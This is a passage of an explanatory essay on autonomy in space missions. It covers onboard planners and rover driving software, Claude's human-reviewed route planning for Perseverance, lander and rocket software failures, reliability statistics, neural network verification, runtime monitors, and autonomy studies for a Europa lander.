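After the deadlock, the Ames group tested whether its tools could have caught it. One team read the code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team received those lines on Saturday without being told where the error might be, and by Sunday it had found the deadlock with its model checker. The test was not fully blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise does show that the method could find this error once somebody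 had selected the right part of the program.

### Choosing what to look at

NASA's next long trial of onboard planning took place in Earth orbit, where software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft ran aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003. The software searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and a planner called CASPER then rearranged the satellite's schedule to observe them again. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA also used the satellite to test a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults.

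In 2007, engineers proposed two programs, CASPER and AEGIS, for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which had landed in 2004. AEGIS picks rocks for an instrument to examine. According to JPL's history of its planning software, AEGIS was approved and was in use from 2010, but CASPER was not approved.

Mission managers risked much less with AEGIS, which chooses rocks for a rover to study, because a poor choice wastes only one measurement. Without it, scientists on Earth must wait for pictures after a drive before they can choose a rock, which can delay the work by a day. AEGIS finds rocks in a picture taken by the rover, ranks them by criteria the scientists have set, and aims the instrument at the best one. On Curiosity, the instrument is a laser that reveals what a rock is made of. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS had hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93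 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 24 per cent if the rover had pointed the laser blindly.

### Driving without a driver

Rover drivers on Earth choose waypoints along a route, and Perseverance's AutoNav software finds a way between them. AutoNav photographs the ground as the rover rolls, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards, and steers around both the hazards and any areas the drivers have marked as forbidden. On 11 October 2026 the rover reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

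JPL says that AutoNav evaluated the terrain for more than 90 per cent of that distance, against about 5 per cent for the earlier version on Spirit and Opportunity. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts Curiosity's share of autonomous driving at 6.2 per cent. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75 per cent of the distance it drove up to December 2025. For another 23 per cent, it followed a path sent from Earth, whether or not it was also mapping the ground. The 75 per cent figure is the better measure of how much the rover decided for itself, because AutoNav can evaluate terrain without choosing the path. It is still far above the figure for any earlier rover.

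AutoNav also stops being useful where the ground exceeds the limits engineers have set. At first, the software could not plan a path that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees, a limit based on how Curiosity's test vehicle had coped with pure sand. That was enough for most of the crater floor, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024, steeper and rockier ground prevented any self-driving. Engineers ran simulations to check that they could safely relax the limits, and rewrote parts of the software.

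Late that year the rover reached ground so featureless that it could not measure its own movement, which it does by tracking features between pictures. Two drives ended in faults. For the third, the drivers turned off the usual fault response and let the rover continue as long as it got one good measurement every 20 metres. The rover could not have worked out this exception itself. The drivers knew from its mechanical design that it could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm.

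Engineers have since removed one reason for rovers to stop. The uncertainty in a rover's position grows as it drives, and until recently people had to correct the error by comparing pictures with a map. In February 2026 Perseverance made the correction itself after a 159-metre drive. The calculation ran on a commercial processor with at least 46 unreliable bits of memory, so engineers programmed the rover to repeat it until two answers agreed to within about ten centimetres. The first attempt hit a memory error, and the next two matched.

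### A timetable that the rover rewrites

On 5 October 2023, 16 years after managers turned CASPER down, Perseverance began using a scheduler called the Onboard Planner, which addresses the inefficiency of planning with cautious estimates. Nobody can predict exactly how long a drive or drilling will take, or how much energy the heaters will need on a given morning, so operators overestimate and add a margin. As JPL (2024) explains, this leaves the rover with time and energy that it doesn't use.

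With the Onboard Planner, people still choose the activities, but the rover decides when to do them, when to sleep and how to manage its energy. It draws up a new schedule when a plan starts, when it wakes up, when an activity fails, is cancelled, or finishes early or late by more than a set amount, and when a timer goes off (JPL, 2025). For example, if a drive ends 40 minutes early, the rover can bring the next observation forward instead of sitting idle.

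*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 Perseverance's onboard planner had run for more than 700 Martian days, carried out over 12,000 activities and revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) says that the planner has cut idle time significantly, and *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that it raised scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent.

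### Two routes from a language model

In December 2025 JPL engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, choose Perseverance's waypoints for two drives, a job that belongs to the rover's drivers. Claude is a much more general kind of AI, which people also use to write emails and software.

Claude, the model that planned the route, ran on Earth. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that it analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave it data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

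Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves, making small changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's announcement describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, but this is strictly true only of the first draft, because the version sent to Mars included the drivers' changes.

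Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, both well short of its one-day record of 412 metres. AutoNav was still available to steer it around obstacles between waypoints. The drives showed that the model could produce a usable route. But there were only two, each followed human correction, and the rover had a second safety system on board, so they can't show how often the model would produce a dangerous route.

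This was general-purpose AI under human review, and the rover carried no language model. Humans could review the drive plans because the rover stays parked until its commands arrive. Under the timing test, the drivers' work is costly supervision, and Anthropic reports a saving in labour. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route.

The tool has not yet replaced the drivers. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) described NASA as testing it, and in JPL's account of the distance record two months later, rover planners on Earth still select the waypoints.

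Learned software has begun to run aboard spacecraft too, but on narrower jobs. In July 2025, JPL tested a small satellite that looks ahead along its orbit, uses a trained image classifier to find clouds, and decides within about 90 seconds whether the view below will be worth photographing. That October, researchers at the University of Würzburg used a neural network they had trained in simulation to turn a small satellite to a new orientation. In both cases, people had set the task and the available actions.

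### Why it took 24 years

Remote Agent's creators expected faster progress. Nayak and colleagues wrote in 1999 that NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems, but it was another 24 years before an onboard planner managed a Mars rover's daily schedule.

Mission managers worried about what Nayak and colleagues call the perceived risk that a planner will put together sequences nobody has tested. Bernard and colleagues replied that Remote Agent was the same kind of system as ordinary fault protection, which also acts on the spacecraft's current state without an operator's command. They argued that engineers could predict the behavior of both within certain bounds and gain confidence in both through testing. The comparison is fair up to a point, but fault protection chooses among a small number of responses that engineers have written out and can test one by one, whereas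 a planner can combine activities in far more ways than anyone can test.

Remote Agent's tests gave the managers some support. The testers had assumed the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. When the schedule shrank from six days to two, the spare time between activities disappeared and the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time. The team discovered this only in 1999, too late to repeat all its tests, so it chose a scenario that avoided the difficulty. Even in that scenario, the planner would have failed at about 0.5 per cent of the possible starting times.

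Correcting a known error could be risky as well. As the flight approached, a review board rejected six of the last ten changes programmers proposed, because each would have altered software that had already passed its tests. Perseverance's managers are similarly careful because they want the rover to be working when a future lander comes for its rock samples. Maimone and colleagues count only two small in-flight patches so far, about one every 30 months. Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years.

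The researchers complain that caution has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Losing a rover to faulty software would be a public disaster that managers would have to explain, but no accident report records the hours a healthy rover sits idle because its operators allowed too much time for a drive. The gain of more than 10 per cent suggests that the loss from this idle time was substantial. But it doesn't prove that managers were wrong in 2007, because Spirit and Opportunity were older and had less computing power, and a planner that worked on Perseverance might not have worked on them.

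Chien attributes the eventual approval to years of analysis, prototypes and testing, followed by a gradual introduction and operator training. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, also treat testing as central to the planner's acceptance. The designers gave the planner less freedom than Remote Agent had. It schedules activities that people have requested, and once it has placed one, it does not go back and try a different arrangement. The designers ruled out such rearranging to save computing time, but this also makes the schedule easier for operators on Earth to predict.

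## Checking flight software before launch

Nobody can intervene once a Mars landing has begun, so engineers have to rely on checks made on Earth instead of live supervision. Through verification, they check whether the system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and through validation, they check whether the specification suits the real task. Both are needed because software that meets a flawed specification can still crash a lander.

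| Method | What engineers do | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Read the specification for gaps, contradictions and false assumptions | A fact that none of the reviewers knows |
| Coding rules | Ban constructions that make programs unpredictable | Tidy code that does the wrong thing |
| Randomly varied simulation | Simulate thousands of flights under different conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out |
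| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Connect real flight equipment to a simulator | Faults in any part that a model replaces |
| Model checking | Search every order of events in a simplified program | Faults in whatever they simplified away |
| Runtime assurance | Add a simple, trusted monitor that can override a complex controller | Dangers that nobody defined or that the sensors miss |

Coding rules for flight software typically forbid loops with no fixed limit, because they might never end. They also forbid a program from claiming more memory once it is running, because the memory might run out.

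In Monte Carlo analysis, engineers give each uncertain quantity, such as the wind or the capsule's tilt, a range of values. A computer picks a random value from each range, simulates the flight, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of safe landings indicates how much margin the design has.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator feeds artificial signals to the real flight computer. The computer commands simulated thrusters, and the simulator calculates how the spacecraft would move and sends the next signals. The test can reveal timing and wiring faults that a pure simulation misses. Model checking can reveal errors that depend on rare timing, such as the deadlock that froze Remote Agent.

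### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose that a program has the same probability of failure, p, on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 100 trials. The rule also works for hours of continuous running. It holds only if the trials resemble real use and the testers can recognise a wrong answer. Strictly speaking, every change to the software restarts the count.

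A space agency willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of losing a lander to its software would need 300 representative trials without a failure. By the same rule, airliner software with a target of one failure in a billion hours would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. They gave the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and the equipment is so expensive that teams can rarely test more than ten copies.

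One of two possible shortcuts is to record how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and to extend the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

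The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let a vote decide the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independent errors would coincide only about three times in a trillion runs. But programming errors come from bad reasoning, and separate teams can reason badly about the same thing. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that errors coincided much more often than independence would predict. Rarer coincidences are harder to rule out, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

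Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to see the first failure after only about 1.3 years of testing. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that act continuously, such as flight controls.

Butler and Finelli argue that a program may be as reliable as its makers hope, but that testing cannot demonstrate this beforehand. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

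A computer can simulate ten thousand landings in the time it takes to prepare one real test. Ten thousand clean runs would put the simulated failure rate below 0.03 per cent, but that bound applies to real landings only if the simulator includes everything on Mars that affects a landing.

### Facts that never reached the specification

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It used two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, trace the loss through these steps:

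1. A function for aligning the units before lift-off kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. Ariane 4 had needed this so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number that depended on this speed grew unusually large.
3. The program tried to convert the number to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767, and the conversion caused an error.
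4. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. It gave no protection against a design error, because both units ran the same program.

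Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was correct for Ariane 4, whose flights had never suffered the failure. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. Lions and colleagues conclude that tests with realistic flight signals would have exposed the fault.

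They blame errors in both specification and design. The shutdown followed the specification, which wrongly treated every error as a hardware fault. Leaving the conversion unprotected was a design choice, and the engineers could have seen it was unsafe if the specification had included the new trajectory.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999, probably because of a false touchdown signal. Its three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt could make a sensor in a leg register contact for between 5 and 33 thousandths of a second. The software read each sensor 100 times a second, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and never cleared that record. At 40 metres it checked that the sensors were working, and they would have passed because they no longer registered contact. The software would then have read the old record and shut down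 the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour.

The code met the software requirements but broke the requirements for the whole lander, which prohibited any use of the touchdown readings until just before landing. The software requirements omitted this prohibition. Neither document mentioned the false signals, although engineers had seen them when testing the legs. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan required a check for immunity to brief signals, and that engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting its wiring.

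Investigators later tested the legs of a sister lander twice at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to shut down the engines. This is strong evidence that a false signal caused the loss, but the lost lander sent no data during its descent. The investigators also considered other causes plausible, including loss of control and unsuitable ground, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

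In both projects, somebody already knew the key fact, but it was missing from the software requirements. Programmers could not have learned it there, and tests based on those requirements would not have covered it.

### Trusting the wrong measurement

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the capsule swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes what followed.

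The sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if the capsule were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The radar then began measuring the distance to the ground. The software calculated height by multiplying this distance by the cosine of the capsule's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of four kilometres would become a height of minus 3.9 kilometres.

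The software detected that the radar and the motion sensors disagreed. Its designers had assumed that the radar would be at fault if this happened. But the lander needed radar to land, so after five seconds the software used the radar's readings anyway, still combined with the wrong orientation. The calculated height was below zero, so the software released the parachute and started the thrusters. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

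The inquiry found that the software had performed as expected. Its specification was wrong about two things. Engineers expected the parachute to behave more gently than it did, and they believed that the sensor's flag would last 15 milliseconds. The flag lasted much longer, but nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably have gone undiscovered.

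Engineers had a warning from one simulation before the crash, in which the capsule turned faster than 150 degrees per second, but they did not follow it up with a study of the worst case. After the crash, NASA ran its own, more realistic parachute model, and many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. As with Ariane 5, the complete test did not include the component that failed. Engineers could check only the sensor's wiring on the hardware test bench, so they could not have found the problem there.

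Some of the inquiry's recommendations were simple, such as programming the lander to reject a negative height, or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within one second.

The first Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023 after its software rejected correct altitude measurements. As the lander passed over a crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace (2023) explains that the software had a filter to discard readings that differed greatly from the lander's own estimate, in case the sensor broke. After the sharp rise, the filter discarded the correct readings. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second and completed its landing sequence about five kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell.

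The filter worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that only a faulty sensor could cause such a large jump. ispace had changed the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The company lost a second lander in June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports problems with that lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

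Nobody on Earth could have saved Schiaparelli or Mars Polar Lander in time. It is less clear whether controllers could have saved Hakuto-R. A signal takes under three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and the lander was still descending slowly after its scheduled landing time, so the delay alone did not prevent a rescue. But controllers would have needed to notice the error and have a suitable command ready, and the lander would have needed enough fuel to fly down another five kilometres.

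### Ingenuity leaves familiar ground

NASA's engineers designed Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, for up to five flights in 30 days. It made 72 in almost three years before it was lost, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

The Ingenuity helicopter measured its speed by tracking pebbles and other features with a downward-looking camera. Its designers intended this method for flat, well-textured ground. By the end of 2023, the helicopter had reached smooth sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the ground below that flight as the widest stretch of nearly featureless terrain the helicopter had crossed.

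The Mars helicopter Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short hop straight up and down. About 20 seconds after take-off, its software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. The helicopter probably came down with too much sideways speed, struck the slope of a sand ripple and tilted so abruptly that all four blades snapped. Håvard Grip, its first chief pilot, told SpaceNews that steep slopes might have contributed to the failure.

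Under the 3/n rule, 71 survived flights would put the chance of losing the helicopter on the next one below about 4 per cent. That figure would have been misleading for Flight 72, which crossed sand. Most of the earlier flights had crossed easier, pebbly plains, so they were weak evidence about the risk over sand. It was still reasonable to keep flying, because the helicopter had long outlived its purpose as a cheap experiment and endangered nobody.

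### Proving things about neural networks

Engineers wrote the programs behind these losses line by line, and investigators could find the faulty step by reading the code. A neural network is harder to check. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the network gives good answers on examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer cannot find a mistake by reading them. The specification is also difficult to write. An engineer can state precisely that an altitude must not be negative, but cannot define "a dangerous rock" by the brightness of each pixel.

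Researchers therefore try to prove narrower statements. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give the general form in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*: for every input in a stated region, the output has a stated property. For an image classifier, the region is usually all images that differ from one chosen picture by no more than a small amount per pixel, and the property is that the network gives them all the same, correct label. A proof covers every image in the region, which contains far too many to test individually.

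Most tools work by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. Suppose that two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1, and that the network calculates x + y and x − y and then adds the results. The y cancels out, so the answer is 2x and lies between −2 and 2. The method that needs the least computation does not account for both intermediate results depending on the same inputs. It calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each, adds the ranges, and gets −4 to 4. Engineers therefore cannot use it to prove that the answer stays below 3, although it does. Better methods keep track of the shared inputs but use more memory.

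If the ranges are still too wide, a tool can split the problem into cases and check each separately. Given enough time, this settles the question, but the number of cases can double with each neuron the tool has to split on. For a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be checked. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. They also completed a proof for a large version of ResNet, an image classifier, trained on small photographs in 100 categories.

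Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams, and its problems ranged from small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision to large image classifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

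Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a result very close to the limit can change with the order in which a processor adds the numbers. Some researchers therefore verify the neural network as the actual program that will run, including its rounding. This is much harder, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), current tools of this kind can handle networks of at most 64 to 512 neurons.

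Even a perfect proof of this sort gives little assurance about unfamiliar scenes. It can guarantee that slight noise will not change how a network labels one photograph of a rock, but the network may still fail to recognise the next rock, which may look different from every photograph that engineers checked.

Aviation regulators judge ordinary flight software mainly by how a company developed it, rather than by measured failure rates. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers trace code to requirements. For the most critical functions, they also show that their tests have exercised each condition in every decision. Neither kind of evidence works well for a neural network, because its requirements do not map onto its weights and a handful of inputs can exercise all of its code. In 2024 the American and European aviation authorities published plans for certifying learned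 components. Both authorities distinguished networks whose training ends before approval from networks that keep learning in service. The second kind is harder to approve because the version in use is no longer the one that engineers checked.

Space agencies have so far used learned software mostly where a mistake would do little harm, as on JPL's cloud-spotting satellite, or where a separate check can catch it, as with Claude's routes for Perseverance.

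### Letting a simple monitor overrule a complex controller

Engineers may not need to verify a complex controller if they can contain its mistakes. In runtime assurance, the complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple monitor tracks the machine's state. If the next command could bring the machine too close to a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have checked thoroughly.

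A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At two metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at half a metre per second squared, that distance is five metres. To keep the vehicle from hitting a wall, the monitor only has to measure the distance to the wall and brake when it falls to five metres. Even if a neural network that nobody understands chooses the route, the vehicle will stop in time, provided that the sensor and brakes work and the wall does not move. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft follows the same principle.

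This is the best available way to handle unverifiable software, because engineers have to prove only a few lines of code correct. It also fits Johnson and Butler's advice in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design a system with proof in mind and keep the number of interacting parts low.

However, the monitor depends on its measurements. Suppose Schiaparelli had carried a monitor to prevent engine shutdown more than ten metres above the ground. It would have allowed the shutdown if it used the calculated height, which was negative, but would have blocked it if it read the radar's distance directly. The filter on Hakuto-R was itself a simple safeguard, and it caused the loss of the lander by discarding good data.

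A spacecraft also needs a safe action to switch to, and for a lander in mid-descent that means a backup that can land it. The Schiaparelli inquiry believed that the lander had enough equipment to attempt a backup landing even after its orientation error, but nobody had written the software for it.

Above all, engineers must be able to define the unsafe states in terms the monitor can measure. For a vehicle near a wall, one distance is enough. For an office agent that answers customers, engineers can limit refunds, but they have no similar formula for a reply that is polite and plausible but wrong.

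## Outer-planet and interstellar probes

Engineers had decades of Mars data for testing Perseverance's landing software. They would have far less data for a first landing on an icy moon of Jupiter or Saturn. Such a lander might also run out of power within weeks, and a probe at another star would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. These missions are the strongest case for putting general-purpose intelligence aboard a machine, because designers cannot list what it will encounter and it often cannot wait for advice.

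### A lander with a thirty-day battery

Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean under its ice. JPL has studied a lander that would dig at least ten centimetres into the surface, collect samples and test them for signs of life. The lander remains a concept. Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in October 2024, should arrive in April 2030 but will only fly past the moon, according to The Debrief's *NASA Field Tests New Robot That Could Search Jupiter’s Moon Europa*.

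A Europa lander's computer would have to do more during descent than Perseverance's did. Perseverance had a stored hazard map, but the best existing pictures of Europa have a resolution of about six metres per pixel, and even Europa Clipper's won't show hazards on the scale of a lander. Hand (2022) describes a laser sensor that would map an area 100 metres across from a height of 500 metres, in enough detail to show lumps of ice five centimetres wide. The computer would use this map to find flat ground and steer to the nearest safe spot.

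After landing, the batteries would last about 30 days. *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions* (Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, 2023) gives a signal delay of 45 minutes, or 90 minutes for a round trip. Europa's orbit also puts Earth out of view for 42 of every 84 hours. The lander would therefore have at most nine 42-hour contact periods, and the number of questions people could answer in that time depends mainly on how long they take to decide.

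| Time people need to decide | Full exchanges in one contact period | Exchanges in nine periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 252 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 36 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 9 |

People could also work through each gap in contact and have one more answer ready when it ended. But the schedule is tightest just after landing, when the team knows least. The plan calls for the first excavation within 84 hours of landing, which leaves time for only one exchange with the lander before it digs. Controllers of Phoenix, which dug into Martian soil in 2008, used several exchanges to compare possible sites.

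Suppose something unexpected happens at a random moment and people need eight hours to decide what to do. If Earth stays in view long enough, the answer arrives after nine and a half hours. If Earth sets before then, the answer takes almost two days on average, and if Earth is already out of view, it takes about 30 hours. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average wait is 24 hours. Ten such events would take up a third of the mission. The lander could still take pictures and listen for quakes while it waited, but it could not continue digging.

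Safe mode is a poor response to faults on Europa. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends fault responses that restore a short-lived lander to working order or make safe mode unnecessary. But *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that bad software can end a mission immediately.

Humans could supervise most surface work on Europa, but the lander would collect fewer samples. The deadline also depends partly on the lander's design. Hand reports that low-risk changes to the power system could extend the lander's life to 60 days or more. The team also studied a longer-lived nuclear-powered version, but rejected it because it would add weight and heat and make it harder to keep Europa free of contamination. These reasons were sensible, but the lander's need to act alone came partly from the decision to use a battery.

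### What the lander's software decided

Wagner and colleagues built a prototype of the lander's software and ran it through 12 simulated missions. The software chose where to dig and which samples to take, judged whether a sample contained signs of life, and decided which data to send home. It also had to detect when the remaining energy was only just enough to transmit the important data it had not yet sent, then stop all other work and transmit until the battery died.

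The software gave each possible plan a list of scores, in an order of importance that people had set. It compared two plans by their first scores and looked at the second scores only if the first were equal, and so on down the list. A plan with one sample therefore beat a plan with any number of quake recordings. Other rules limited the lander to three samples from one site and required it to move on after the first sample without signs of life. People on Earth controlled the first three rounds of digging and sampling, then decided whether to let the software continue by itself.

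The lander's actions were just as limited. *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 basic commands, such as "Excavate Site", "Collect Sample" and "Downlink". The job was known even though the place was not, and the software needed only narrow autonomy to do it.

The team tried two programs for choosing the next step. TRACE follows a flowchart drawn by people, while MEXEC searches through possible plans and picks the one with the best scores. Both met most of the tests' criteria. Because TRACE does not look ahead, it sometimes produced a large batch of data just before the final transmission and then lacked the energy to send it. MEXEC once began the final transmission too early, found that it had energy left over, and went back to collecting data, a response nobody had programmed. But MEXEC's operators could not always tell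 why it had chosen an action, or predict how changing a score would alter the mission.

Asking Earth for advice uses energy as well as time. In the baseline mission, where every sample showed signs of life, TRACE collected six samples and returned 7,167 megabits of data, which takes about 40 hours to send at the normal rate of 50 kilobits per second. Transmission used nearly half of the battery's energy, and listening for commands used another 19 per cent.

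The lander collected fewer samples in the two missions where people intervened, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that operators should rarely overrule the software. The evidence for this is weak. In one of the two missions, according to Russino and colleagues, the new instructions told the lander to take a single sample from each site whatever its value, which would reduce the number of samples even without a delay. The simulated operators also had no special insight into the samples, so the simulation included the drawbacks of asking them but not the main benefit. A real scientist might look at a picture and see that the lander was digging in the wrong place.

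Russino and colleagues simulated four ways of running a simpler mission, 50 times each. The lander did worst with a fixed plan and no way to recover from failures. It did better when people on Earth repaired the plan, better still when it could adjust the timing itself, and best when it could also write new plans. The researchers assumed that each task had a 10 per cent chance of failing and that the lander could resolve 72 per cent of failures without help. Given those assumptions, the order of the results is not surprising, and the size of the benefit depends on whether the figures would hold on Europa.

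The software also ran on real hardware. In August 2022 a prototype lander on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska used TRACE to choose a site, dig ten centimetres down and collect 100 grams of material. The team carried out 58 sampling tests there, with engineers close by.

A later project used a more general kind of AI. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o choose sampling sites for a robot arm at JPL. Other software first divided a camera picture into objects. GPT-4o ranked them by scientific interest and by how easy they looked to scoop up, and the arm then pushed a probe into the chosen spots to check that they were soft enough. The process took 8 minutes 40 seconds from the first picture to a confirmed site. Operators could also tell the system in ordinary words to be cautious or adventurous.

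The model ran on OpenAI's computers and the robot reached it over the internet, but a lander on Europa could not reach a model this way. Perseverance's processor is about a thousand times slower than a 2016 desktop chip, so a lander would need much better hardware or a much smaller model. Even in this design, a severe fault, such as a joint that could not be repaired, sent the robot into safe mode to wait for people.

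### Titan and Enceladus

Dragonfly, NASA's next mission to the surface of an outer-planet moon, will be under much less time pressure. NASA plans to launch the car-sized, eight-rotor aircraft in July 2028 and land it on Saturn's moon Titan in 2034. A nuclear generator will recharge its battery, and the mission should last more than three years.

People cannot supervise Dragonfly's flights, since a signal takes more than an hour to reach Earth and a flight lasts minutes. But Dragonfly will usually fly only about once every Titan day, which lasts 16 Earth days, and Earth is in view for about half of that. If people need eight hours for each decision, they can complete about 18 exchanges between one flight and the next, and more than a thousand over the whole mission, compared with 36 on Europa. The designers have used this time to reduce what the aircraft must do without human help. It can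 fly over a possible landing site, take measurements, and return to ground already known to be safe. Scientists on Earth can then study the measurements before they send the aircraft to the new site.

A robot in a vent on Enceladus, another of Saturn's moons, could less easily wait for instructions. Water from an underground ocean sprays out through cracks in the ice, and JPL built a snake-like robot called EELS to climb down one. EELS would have to keep pressing against both walls to hold itself up while the spray pushed it back. In September 2023 the team lowered a prototype into a shaft in Canada's Athabasca Glacier, where it descended about 1.5 metres without human control. JPL calls EELS an early technology project, and no approved mission will carry it.

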